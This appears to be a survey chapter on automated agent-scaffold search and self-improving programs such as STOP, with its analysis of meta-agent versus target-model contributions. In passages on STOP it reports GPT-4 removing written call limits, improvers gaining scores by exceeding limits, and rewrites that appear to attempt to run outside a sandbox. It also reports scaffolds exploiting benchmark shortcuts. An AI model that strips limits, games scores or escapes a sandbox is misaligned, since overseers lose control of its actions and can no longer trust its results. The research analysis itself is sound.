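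Meta Agent Search writes a whole new agent in each round. Other searches repeatedly edit one scaffold, so small gains can add up. Tian and colleagues published a round-by-round log of such a search. The scaffold was for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and the benchmark was DeepPlanning, which asks for multi-day travel plans. The agent looks up flights, hotels and attractions, and a program scores its plan from 0 to 1 against fixed requirements. The researchers used 48 tasks for the search and kept 72 for the final test.

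Their abstract describes a model that edits "its own harness", but Kimi K3 proposed all the edits. Kimi K3 is much stronger at this task than the target, Qwen3.5-4B. In separate runs on the same 48 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 0.418 without an evolved scaffold and Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.158 with the seed scaffold. The log is therefore another case of a strong meta-agent helping a weak target, F(m, t) in the earlier notation, and does not measure F(t, t).

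In each round, the program ran the current scaffold four times on the 48 tasks. Kimi K3 received a summary of the scores, the kinds of failure and the worst cases. It then proposed two edits. The program tested each edit with four more runs and rejected it if the average score fell by more than 0.02 or if certain failures became more common. The program kept the better surviving edit and measured the new scaffold again. The table lists those second measurements.

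| Round | Edit kept | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seed scaffold | 0.156 |
| 1 | Instructions on the format of a submitted plan | 0.204 |
| 2 | New file of lessons on writing out the plan | 0.221 |
| 3 | Setting to switch on a self-check | 0.225 |
| 4, 5 | None | 0.225 |
| 6 | Tool for looking up coordinates | 0.247 |
| 7 | Code to correct the format of citations | 0.243 |
| 8 | Tool to check that a plan is complete | 0.282 |
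| 9 | Setting for the mid-task checkpoint | 0.281 |
| 10 | Code to prompt for submission | 0.288 |
| 11 | Code to detect plans that were cut off | 0.305, then 0.269 |
| 12 | None | 0.269 |
| 13 | Tool for sorting flights by time | 0.292 |

The score nearly doubled, from 0.156 to 0.292. On the 72 tasks the search never used, it rose from 0.164 to 0.297, so selection luck doesn't explain all of the gain. Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 as noise, and only the changes in rounds 1 and 8 were larger than that.

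To find out which edits mattered, they removed them in groups from the final scaffold. Removing the lessons file from round 2 lowered the score by 0.067 on the search tasks and 0.120 on the held-out tasks. Removing the three tools from rounds 6, 8 and 13 lowered it by 0.071 and 0.090. Removing the evolved code that corrected citations and prompted for submission made no difference beyond noise, and neither did removing three rewritten prompts and settings. The prompts and settings apparently include the edit from round 1, the largest step in the log. Four of the ten accepted edits therefore accounted for most of the measurable gain, though most of these tests used only two runs each.

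One accepted edit, a setting from round 3, did nothing because it switched on a self-check whose prompt file did not exist. The score moved from 0.221 to 0.225, and the rules for accepting edits could not distinguish an edit that never ran from one that ran and made no difference. Tian and colleagues now require evidence that an edit's code has run before they judge the edit. Another accepted edit accidentally removed a limit on repeated identical tool calls.

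Several gains shrank on re-measurement. In rounds 8, 10 and 11, the scaffolds with the winning edits first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. With this much noise, choosing the better of two candidates should inflate the score by less than 0.01 on average, so drift between measurement sessions probably contributed. The round 11 score dropped further, from 0.305 to 0.269, after the researchers doubled the model's context window. The edits did not cause this drop, which is as large as most of the gains in the log.

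A lucky measurement can also mislead the search while it is running. In an earlier search with the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the program compared later candidates against one unusually good measurement and rejected the next eight. Measuring the scaffold again after every accepted edit prevents this.

Gains did accumulate over the 13 rounds. After the first edit the scaffold gained another 0.088, well above the noise, and no later step produced that much alone. But this could have happened without the meta-agent learning anything. If Kimi K3 already knew a dozen useful tricks for planning agents, it could have proposed them in any order, and the program could have kept the ones that worked. A fair control, which Tian and colleagues did not run, would have Kimi K3 propose all 26 edits after seeing only the seed scaffold's runs, and then add them one by one under the same rules.

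The log contains a hint that the feedback mattered. In round 5 the program rejected a written lesson about looking up coordinates, and in round 6 it accepted a tool for the same problem. It also rejected two edits meant to fix cut-off plans before accepting a third. Kimi K3 returned to failures that persisted, and it could tell they had persisted only from the run summaries.

Other searches by the same researchers depended less on accumulation. With Qwen3.5-9B on the travel tasks, the score rose from 0.305 to 0.377 in the first round and reached only 0.390 by the end. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks, 13 rounds raised the same model's score from 0.234 to 0.375. One edit in round 10, which kept two recent web pages in view instead of one, accounted for 0.12 of that gain. Three edits accepted in earlier rounds had never run because of a bug. When most of the gain comes from one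 good idea, drawing many independent proposals could have found it too.

Feedback can guide the meta-agent only toward the problems that the feedback shows. Kimi K3's summaries began with statistics about the scaffold's checks and omitted the scorer's breakdown of which requirements the plans had failed. Its edits mostly helped Qwen3.5-4B finish and submit a plan, while failures due to poor planning remained. The researchers think these failures remained partly because of the missing breakdown and partly because of the limits of a model whose weights stay fixed. When they put the breakdown first in the summaries for another model, Gemma 4 12B, the gain was within noise.

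How a search chooses among its earlier designs may matter as well. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes a search that stores every scored scaffold in a tree and can return to an older branch when a newer one stalls. With the same budget of 15 candidates, this search beat Meta-Harness by 7.21 points on TAU2-bench and 6.60 on SWE-bench Verified, its two largest margins across six benchmarks. Both searches use earlier results, so the comparison doesn't measure what either gains over independent proposals.

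### When a search pays for itself

A search also has to recover its cost. The Stanford researchers describe the cost of answering n questions as C₀ + n × c, where C₀ is the one-time cost of designing the agent, including every scoring run, and c is the cost of running it on one question. They ask how many questions it takes before the designed agent's cost per correct answer falls below that of the best seed agent.

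If the designed agent has accuracy p, and the seed agent costs c′ per question and has accuracy p′, some algebra puts the break-even point at

n = C₀ / (p × c′/p′ − c).

The search pays for itself only if it raises accuracy by a larger factor than it raises the running cost. Suppose the seed agent costs 1 cent a question and gets half of them right, so a correct answer costs 2 cents. A designed agent costs 1.1 cents a question and gets 60% right. It saves 0.1 cents a question compared with getting the same number of correct answers from the seed agent, so a $20 search pays for itself after 20,000 questions. If the designed agent cost 1.2 cents a question, a correct answer would still cost 2 cents and the search would never pay for itself.

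In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, only the parallel searches broke even, and only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions. No number of questions was enough on math and science, or for any search that read earlier designs. The parallel searches raised math accuracy by about a third, so their agents must have raised the cost per question by even more. On average, agents from the cumulative searches cost the most to run and those from the parallel searches cost the least, but all cost more than the seeds. Each proposal also costs more as the archive grows, because GPT-4o has to read all of it every round.

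This criterion fits work in which a correct answer has the same value wherever it comes from. A firm that needs as many correct answers as possible to a fixed set of questions might be willing to pay more for each one.

The budget for a search could instead go directly to the tasks, for example by letting the agent try each one several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares these approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with similar budgets. Automated scaffold search did no better than the simpler methods, and the scaffolds it found carried over poorly to held-out tasks.

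The same work found gains when the search adapted a scaffold to each task separately. With matched budgets, this beat the search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench. A player has to discover the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it, so the feedback contains information the meta-agent could not have had before the search. But a scaffold fitted to one game may not help with the next, so these gains reflect solving a particular task more than designing a generally better agent.

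## The Self-Taught Optimizer and its reruns with weaker models

In Meta Agent Search and in the 13-round search on travel planning, a strong model wrote the scaffold and a weaker one ran inside it. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024) used one model for both jobs. They wrote a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then had it improve itself. The program got better over several rounds with GPT-4 and worse, on average, with two weaker models. Each change of model changed both the scaffold's writer and the model running inside it, so these results are not direct evidence that a strong meta-agent is necessary.

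### A program that rewrites itself

An improver, I, is a program with three inputs: a scoring function u, a starting solution s and a language model L. It returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The new solution should score much higher than the old one. In STOP, the solutions are programs. For instance, s might be a crude algorithm for a puzzle, and u might run it on test cases and return the share of correct answers. The improver also gets a text description of u, mostly its source code, so that L's prompt includes the scoring criteria and limits.

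To score an improver, Zelikman and colleagues run it on a set D of tasks, each with its own u and s, and average the results. They call this average the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u( I(u, s, L) ), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

An improver is itself a program, and û scores programs of that kind. An improver can therefore take û as its scoring function and its own code as the starting solution. STOP repeats this step:

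Iₖ = Iₖ₋₁( û, Iₖ₋₁, L )

People wrote the seed improver, I₀. It rewrites itself into I₁, which rewrites itself into I₂, and so on. Because the improver produced in each round does the rewriting in the next, STOP meets the narrow definition of self-improvement.

The seed improver is only a few lines long. Its prompt describes L as an expert programmer especially skilled at optimizing algorithms, includes the current solution and the scoring code, and asks for a better version based on a "novel and non-trivial" idea. The program requests several replies at once, extracts the code from each and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues tried other prompts and kept the one that drew the most novel proposals from GPT-4.

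In these formulas, L is the meta-agent when an improver rewrites its own code. It is the target when û scores an improver on the tasks in D, because it then writes the solutions that determine the score. L's weights don't change, which is why Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP "is not full recursive self-improvement".

### The runs with GPT-4

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each instance has a hidden subset of the positions in a ten-bit string. A string has the label 1 if it contains an odd number of ones in the hidden positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the hidden positions are the second and the seventh, a string with ones in both gets the label 0. The program receives 100 labeled strings, a few of them mislabeled, and must predict the labels of 20 new ones. The researchers chose this puzzle because it is hard, it is quick to score, and its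 solutions are harder to find online than those of better-known puzzles.

Guessing scores 50%. A good program could score close to 100%, because it can check all 1,024 subsets of the ten positions. With 5% of the labels wrong, as in the published scoring code, the right subset agrees with about 95 of the 100 labels and a typical wrong one with about 50. With the seed improver, GPT-4 averaged about 61%, so most of its programs must have failed or done little better than guessing. An improver can raise that average by finding a working program more often.

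Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and tested each improver on 50 new instances of the parity puzzle. The mean score rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, although a single run may not improve in every round. The prompt contained placeholders instead of the task, so GPT-4 did not see the puzzle while it rewrote the improver and could not add a trick specific to parity. However, parity scores determined which version was kept.

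The STOP paper also reports two baselines, each averaged over ten runs. The first asks GPT-4 for one improvement and does no scoring. It reached 57.7% ± 3.0, or 49.6% ± 3.5 if runs that ended in an error are included. The second, a greedy improver, makes as many calls as the rules permit, keeps the best result and repeats until the budget runs out. It reached 64.2% ± 0.9. The seed improver, which scored 61%, stops after one batch of replies, so using the rest of the budget in a simple loop adds about 3 points. The greedy score is therefore a fairer baseline for STOP than the seed's.

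A rising mean also doesn't prove that the recursion helped, because I₀ might have produced equally good improvers if it had done the rewriting in every round. Neither baseline tests this. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a newer system that edits itself, includes a control in which the first meta-agent does all the editing.

Some apparent gains came from faults in the scoring rather than from self-improvement or transferred knowledge. In an early version, a rewritten program returned its predictions in an unexpected array shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1000%. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, improvers that exceeded them scored higher, so the search selected them. GPT-4 also tended to delete the written limits from the improver's code in the name of "simplification".

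### The improved improver on other tasks

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round of a parity run, and applied it unchanged to five other tasks, again with GPT-4. In 3SAT, the goal is to find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. In Maxcut, it is to divide a network into two groups so that the connections between them have the largest possible total weight. The other three are a string puzzle from a programming contest, a problem of assigning facilities to locations, and the parity puzzle without wrong labels.

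| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Facility assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improved improver scored highest on every task, though by only 1.5 points on facility assignment. Zelikman and colleagues give no error margins for these scores, and they picked this improver because it did well on parity.

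The published code of the improved improver suggests that much of the gain came from drawing more samples. The seed improver requests one batch of programs from GPT-4. The improved one requests three, at low, medium and high temperature (a setting that controls how varied the replies are), and keeps the best program from all of them. Every batch starts from the original solution rather than building on an earlier success. A line meant to adjust the temperatures in response to the scores has no effect, because the loop's three values are already fixed when it runs.

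Extra samples alone can't account for the 3SAT result. Tripling the batches helps most if each batch either finds a program that solves every formula or finds nothing useful. In that case, the seed's score of 21.2% is the chance that a batch succeeds, and at least one of three independent batches succeeds with probability 1 − 0.788³, or about 51%. The improved improver scored 75.1%. The varied temperatures and luck in either measurement may each explain some of the remaining 24 points. On Maxcut the same calculation gives a maximum of 93%, so more attempts could explain the whole gain there.

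### The reruns with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, using 25 runs instead of five. With GPT-3.5, the mean score fell over the rounds, and only three of the 25 runs improved by at least 3%.

Even those three may be partly due to chance. If the greedy baseline's margin of 0.9 points over ten runs is a standard error, single runs have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If GPT-3.5's runs varied as much, a run with no real improvement would still gain at least 3 points about one time in seven. This comparison is rough because the baseline used another model. Zelikman and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 did sometimes write a better improver.

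They describe several ways in which GPT-3.5 failed. Some of its strategies did little harm to a short solution but damaged the much longer improver. One strategy replaced random strings in the code, with a low probability for each line. If each line had a 1% chance of breaking, a 10-line program would survive intact about 90% of the time and a 60-line program about 55%. Such a strategy can look harmless when û tests it on a short parity program and then ruin the improver's own code in the next round.

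Another failure stopped self-improvement. When most proposed changes made solutions worse, the best-scoring improver could be one that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Such an improver returns itself when applied to its own code, so Iₖ equals Iₖ₋₁ in every later round.

GPT-3.5 often had sensible ideas, such as genetic algorithms and local search, but its code was too simple or wrong. Mixtral did poorly at improving the parity programs, and its mean score also fell, though more gradually than GPT-3.5's. Many of its edits were small and harmless, such as rewording the prompt, adding documentation or storing scores to avoid recomputing them.

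GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead, scoring 65% with the seed improver to GPT-4's 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to GPT-4's more ambitious programs, which ran out of time more often. One program trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data.

Before the first round, both models work with the same human-written improver, so the 65% and 61% scores compare them purely as targets. On this puzzle, GPT-3.5 was at least as good a target as GPT-4, and its scores fell only after it began editing the improver. Together with the damage to the improver's code, this suggests that GPT-3.5 was mainly a poor editor. But a more elaborate improver may also need a more capable target than the seed improver does, so GPT-3.5 might have failed to benefit from one no matter what wrote it.

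### One model in two roles

In the notation of the first section, STOP measures F(t, t), the score of a target in a scaffold that it made for itself. The reruns change t, and with it the meta-agent. The four possible pairings of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are:

| | GPT-4 as target | GPT-3.5 as target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as meta-agent | mean score rose | no run |
| GPT-3.5 as meta-agent | no run | mean score fell |

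The two filled cells fit at least two explanations. The strength of the meta-agent may limit the gain, because GPT-3.5 can't write a good improver, in which case one written by GPT-4 would help it. Or the strength of the target may limit the gain, because GPT-3.5 gains little from any improver beyond the seed, including one written by GPT-4. *Dalek* (2026) accurately summarizes the results as a rise under GPT-4 and a fall under weaker models, but that summary doesn't settle which explanation is right.

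Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, study a closely related problem in systems whose improver and task-solving part change together. They prove that if the state of the task-solving part fully determines which improver is in use, no number of runs of such a system can reveal what the improver contributes. In their example, any improver adds 0.1 to system A's score and 0.8 to system B's. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. The remedy is to run both improvers on the same system.

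STOP tests the improver's code by running the seed and the improved improver on the same tasks, from the same initial solutions, with the same model. Chen and colleagues audited published studies and found 26 that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement and claim a better improver. Only four of these, including STOP, compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. They classified the other three results as favorable and STOP's as mixed, probably because STOP had opposite outcomes with strong and weak models. STOP's comparison is sound evidence about the improver's code, but it can't separate the model's two roles.

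The missing run needs only a small change to the formulas. Let m be the model that edits and t the model that writes the solutions:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u( I(u, s, t) )

Iₖ = Iₖ₋₁( û, Iₖ₋₁, m )

STOP always uses the same model for m and t. Running it with GPT-4 as m and GPT-3.5 as t would measure how much a stronger editor helps GPT-3.5. Swapping the models would show whether GPT-4 can use an improver that GPT-3.5 wrote. Zelikman and colleagues report neither run in the main text or appendices.

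Cost was probably not the obstacle. One round with GPT-4 took about 3,000 model calls. A listing in the appendices allows 25 tests of candidate improvers per round, with five trials per test and up to 25 replies per trial, for a maximum of 3,125 replies. If the main runs had similar limits, nearly all the calls went to the target role, and using GPT-4 only as the editor would have added a few dozen GPT-4 calls to each round of a GPT-3.5 run.

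One experiment in the paper changes only the editor. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each write 10,000 rewrites of the same seed improver, then searched the code for signs that it would run outside its sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted programs. They found such signs in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. A warning in the prompt made no significant difference for either model. They did not run the rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show which model writes the better improver.

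All three models are now mostly of historical interest. Based on the GPT-3.5 results, Zelikman and colleagues thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open-weight model of the time. By 2026 the open-weight models in *Self-Harness* were improving their own scaffolds, so the failures of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are a poor guide to what small models can do today. Researchers have also begun to separate the effects of the editing model and the task-solving model. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) varies the two independently, and *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) keeps the target fixed and changes only the meta-agent.

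### Recall or invention

The strategies that GPT-4 wrote into its improvers are mostly textbook methods that programmers have used for decades. The most common was beam search, which keeps the few best solutions found so far and tries to improve each of them. GPT-4 also often proposed genetic algorithms, which combine and randomly alter solutions and keep the best. Another method was simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck and becomes stricter as the search proceeds.

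A few of the proposals resemble scaffolds published only later. Zelikman and colleagues compare the beam search improvers to Tree of Thoughts, which appeared in 2023. Their version of GPT-4 had a training cutoff of September 2021, so these designs did not come from papers about scaffolds. But the model's training data surely covered beam search, and Tree of Thoughts itself applies an old search method to a language model.

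In an appendix on novelty, Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 did not invent genetic algorithms or simulated annealing, and that they can't inspect its training data. They consider judgments of creativity partly subjective, since almost any new optimization method can be seen as a variant of an old one. They claim novelty for searching for such methods automatically and applying them to a language model's own scaffold.

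GPT-4 often adapted old search methods poorly to the task of improving programs. In a small share of its genetic algorithms, it had the language model alter the programs, which can work. In many others, it changed random characters, or cut two programs at random points and joined the pieces, which almost never yields a working program. One local search tried replacing round brackets with square ones. The simulated annealing improver was better suited to the task because it tied the language model's temperature setting to the "temperature" that controls how strict the annealing is.

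The changes also became less inventive over the rounds. Later ones usually refined the idea already in place, for example by storing scores or adding a temperature schedule, even though the seed prompt called for novel ideas. One ten-round run was an exception: it first adjusted the temperature, then added a rule for stopping early, and started alternating between bold and cautious proposals only in the seventh round.

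Most of this is better described as recall applied to a new problem than as invention. GPT-3.5 proposed some of the same methods, so knowing them was evidently not enough. GPT-4's advantage seems to have been in turning familiar ideas into working code, and a stronger model could give a weaker one the benefit of that skill by writing the code for it.

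## How a stronger model's knowledge reaches a weaker one without training

Neither Meta Agent Search nor STOP compared a target's own edits with those of a stronger model. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had eight models write scaffolds for the same weak target, which was itself one of the eight. Their results can therefore be used to distinguish between the gain a target gets from its own scaffold and any further gain it gets from a helper's.

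### Eight meta-agents and one weak target

The researchers, from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, used four published benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want:

- BigToM has 1,200 two-option questions about what a character believes, wants or will do. The answer depends on whether the character noticed a change.
- Hi-ToM has 1,200 questions about nested beliefs, up to four levels deep, such as where Ann thinks that Ben thinks the key is. Some stories include deception.
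- MMToM-QA has 600 two-option questions about a person's goals or beliefs, inferred from what the person does around the house.
- MuMA-ToM has 900 three-option questions about several people, including what one believes about another's goal.

The meta-agent, which Qian and colleagues call the builder, worked inside one of three coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code or Codex. It received instructions, a short example program for calling the target, and 195 labeled questions, a 5% sample of the benchmarks. It could write any kind of scaffold, test it on the 195 questions, study the wrong answers and revise. Each test run counted against its grade, and the median meta-agent used five. A person then ran the submitted scaffold on the hidden set of 3,900 questions.

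The four benchmarks together contain exactly 3,900 questions, so the hidden set seems to include the 195 labeled ones. This overlap matters little because memorizing all 195 answers would add less than 0.005 to the best run's score.

The main score is the plain average of the four accuracies. GPT-5.4-mini, the main target, scored 0.488 when called directly with a simple prompt. It averaged 0.763 over 57 scaffolded runs, all of which scored above 0.488. The best run used a scaffold by GPT-5.5 and reached 0.912, and the paper's headline rise from 0.49 to 0.91 refers to this run. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 when called directly. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.939 with a scaffold that people had designed for such questions.

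Another 15 runs used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the target, for a total of 72.

### Splitting the gain

These searches had no seed scaffold, so the direct-call score of 0.488 stands in for F0(t). The scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini designed for itself averaged 0.681, so the same-model part is 0.681 − 0.488 = 0.193. The table gives the helper part, F(m, t) − F(t, t), for every other meta-agent. Claude Opus 4.7 appears four times because the researchers ran it at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The other models ran at their highest setting.

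| Meta-agent | Runs | GPT-5.4-mini's score | Total gain | Helper part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 0.875 | 0.387 | 0.194 |
| Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 6 | 0.856 | 0.368 | 0.175 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 0.813 | 0.325 | 0.132 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 0.810 | 0.322 | 0.129 |
| Opus 4.7, high effort | 6 | 0.807 | 0.319 | 0.126 |
| Opus 4.7, medium effort | 6 | 0.793 | 0.305 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0.713 | 0.225 | 0.032 |
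| Opus 4.7, low effort | 6 | 0.711 | 0.222 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 6 | 0.681 | 0.193 | none |
| Codex-5.3 | 6 | 0.675 | 0.187 | −0.006 |
| Grok-0.1 | 3 | 0.563 | 0.075 | −0.118 |

With the best meta-agent, half of the gain comes from the target's own editing and the other half, the helper part, comes from the stronger editor. GPT-5.5's helper part has a standard error of about 0.03, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the helper parts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Codex-5.3 and Opus 4.7 at low effort are no larger than the noise, and Grok-0.1 did worse as an editor than the target itself.

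The split also depends on the coding agent. GPT-5.5's helper part is 0.149 when both models run in Cursor and 0.240 when both run in Codex.

The average hides large differences between the benchmarks. The next table compares GPT-5.4-mini's own scaffolds with GPT-5.5's.

| Benchmark | No scaffold | Own scaffold | GPT-5.5's scaffold | Same-model part | Helper part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.503 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.019 |
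| Hi-ToM | 0.569 | 0.649 | 0.803 | 0.080 | 0.154 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.412 | 0.619 | 0.842 | 0.207 | 0.223 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.469 | 0.474 | 0.857 | 0.005 | 0.383 |

The target needed almost no help on BigToM but achieved almost nothing alone on MuMA-ToM. BigToM accounts for over 60% of the same-model part. On the other three benchmarks, the same-model part averages 0.097 and the helper part 0.253, so the stronger model contributed about 2.6 times as much as the target.

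### Effort, platform and target

More reasoning effort made Opus 4.7 a better meta-agent. Its average rose from 0.711 at low effort to 0.793, 0.807 and 0.856 as effort increased. The weights were the same throughout, so differences in what Opus 4.7 knew can't explain the 0.145 gain. With more effort it wrote more code, about 1,000 to 1,300 lines compared with 500 to 650, and put more of the task's logic into it. More validation runs did not predict a better final score (correlation 0.17).

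The coding agent mattered much less. Moving a meta-agent from Cursor to the coding tool made by its model's developer raised the score by 0.013 on average, well within the noise. Opus 4.7 scored lower in Claude Code than in Cursor at low effort, but higher at the three higher effort settings.

Scaffolds helped the stronger target model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, less than they helped GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini scored 0.761 when called directly, and scaffolds written by five meta-agents in Cursor raised its score by 0.110 on average, compared with 0.262 for GPT-5.4-mini. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM. The scaffolds lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of meta-agent and benchmark, mostly where it already did well, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's.

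Qian and colleagues call this a headroom law because the gain on a benchmark correlates (0.75) with the distance between the direct-call score and 1. Part of that correlation is built in, since a low direct-call score raises both the gain and the distance. The pattern is still consistent with *Task-CoEvolve*, where a search found nothing better for a fairly strong target.

The helper part is also smaller when the target model is strong. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.872 with scaffolds it wrote itself, which makes the same-model part 0.111. With scaffolds written by Opus 4.7 at extra-high effort, it scored 0.923, which makes the helper part 0.051. That difference may be noise, because Gemini's three runs with its own scaffolds ranged from 0.834 to 0.939. The best scaffold for Gemini was also one it wrote itself.

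### Published designs recalled from memory

A meta-agent can pass on techniques it learned from published papers during training. The instructions in *AI4AI* forbade searching the internet, so these techniques had to come from the meta-agent's memory, as they mostly did in Meta Agent Search. Of the 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, 45 made it reason step by step before answering, 12 showed it worked examples, 7 added a checking pass and 3 took a vote over several answers.

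Well-known techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and checking passes explain little of the gain. Scaffolds that forced step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.765, and those that did not averaged 0.758. GPT-5.4-mini may already reason that way without the instruction. Scaffolds with a checking pass averaged 0.679, and the rest averaged 0.775, though weaker meta-agents may have used checking passes more often. These averages come from different runs, so they don't isolate the effect of any technique.

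### Solutions compiled into code

Under offloading, the meta-agent works out how to solve a type of question and writes the method as ordinary code. For Hi-ToM, a program can record which characters were in the room each time an object moved, then use that record to compute what each believes about the others' beliefs. The meta-agent does the reasoning once, and the program applies the method to every question with almost no computation.

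Qian and colleagues measured the share of questions that each scaffold answered by code or rules alone. This share averaged about 94% on BigToM, 51% on Hi-ToM, 44% on MMToM-QA and 36% on MuMA-ToM. Scaffolds with a larger share tended to score higher (correlation 0.72), while the amount of code correlated only weakly with the score (0.22).

The correlation partly reflects which model wrote the code. One of GPT-5.4-mini's scaffolds answered 75% of the questions by code and scored 0.749, while one of GPT-5.5's answered 78% by code and scored 0.872. GPT-5.5's rules were right more often, and a mistake in a rule affects every question of that type. Sonnet 4.6's three scaffolds from Claude Code scored 0.669, 0.829 and 0.870, and the researchers trace the largest spreads of this kind to errors in the solver code.

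At the limit of offloading, the model has no role at run time. *AutoHarness* (2026) describes agent designs ranging from code that rejects the model's illegal actions and asks it again to code that picks every action without calling a model. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) measured what the model adds to an agent that plays a planning game. The only clear rise in the win rate came from a layer of planning code that makes no model calls. Adding a language model on top of the later code layers made no visible difference. Models without built-in reasoning, playing alone, did worse than the simplest code layer.

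### BigToM, where the scaffold hardly needs the target

In a hypothetical question modeled on BigToM, a baker believes that a jar holds sugar, and someone refills it with salt. In one version of the story the baker sees this happen, and in the other he doesn't. The task is to say what the baker thinks is in the jar. BigToM questions often state in a recognizable form whether the character saw the change, so a program can find that sentence and pick the matching option without understanding the story.

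All six of GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 1.000 on BigToM, as did five of the six that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. When called directly, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.503 on BigToM and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.49, although Gemini scored 0.98 on MuMA-ToM. Guessing would score about 0.5 on BigToM. Treating every character as having seen the change would score the same, because the character sees it in only half of the stories.

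GPT-5.4-mini evidently could work out the rule when it had labeled examples and time to write code, but it did not apply the rule to each story when asked the question directly. The scaffold mostly answered in its place, so a weaker model in the target's role would probably score about the same. The system around GPT-5.4-mini gained an ability on BigToM, but it is hard to say that the model itself did.

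The same happened beyond BigToM. A GPT-5.5 scaffold that scored 0.908 used code to answer 98% of the 3,900 questions, leaving fewer than 100 to the target model. An Opus 4.7 scaffold that scored 0.879 answered practically all of them with code. The scores attributed to GPT-5.4-mini in those runs therefore came almost entirely from Python programs.

Qian and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, because they see finding structure that a program can exploit as part of what makes a good meta-agent. This defense is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure meta-agents, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how well the system understands people.

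Researchers had the same worry about models without scaffolds. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) found that language models relied on shortcuts in theory-of-mind tests, which its adversarial benchmark was built to reveal. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' cues. A BigToM scaffold should be tested in a similar way, on stories that use unfamiliar words to convey whether the character saw the change.

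### Routing by question type

Of the 57 scaffolds, 54 first identified which benchmark a question came from and then sent it to a prompt or program for that benchmark. This routing gives the target model the meta-agent's knowledge of what kinds of questions exist and what each needs, so the target doesn't have to work that out from a single question.

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 wrote a scaffold for GPT-OSS-20B on three classification tasks, including LawBench. The scaffold chooses a prompt based on the answer labels in the worked examples, and this routing helps on familiar data but fails elsewhere. If the labels average more than 40 characters, the scaffold uses one prompt. If they are shorter and there are at least 30 of them, it uses a second prompt, which allows several labels in one answer. Otherwise it uses a plain prompt. The second prompt suits LawBench because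 one case can involve several criminal charges.

The researchers then ran the scaffold on Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' messages, each with exactly one correct label from a long list of short ones. The code chose the several-label prompt. When a customer living in the United States asked for a new card, the target gave two labels, one of them correct, and the answer counted as wrong. With 64 attempts per question, the share of Banking77 questions solved was 11.33 points lower with the scaffold than with the plain original. The scaffold also scored 6 and 8 points lower on two other new datasets. Its rule relied on a pattern in the original tasks, and the scaffold could not detect that the pattern no longer held.

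### Strict answer formats

All 57 scaffolds enforced an answer format, for instance by telling the target to end with a single letter and extracting that letter with code. The abstract of *AI4AI* lists format enforcement among the main sources of the gain, but comparing the scaffolds can't show how much it contributed, because they all used it.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.412 on MMToM-QA's two-option questions when called directly. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a result this low on 600 questions is very unlikely to be bad luck. Either many correct answers were lost because of an unexpected format, or the model made a systematic mistake, such as choosing the most likely option when the question asked for the least likely. A scaffold can fix either problem without improving the model's reasoning. Of all the techniques, code to handle questions that ask for the least likely option had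 the strongest association with a high score. Scaffolds with this code averaged 0.782, compared with 0.693 for the rest.

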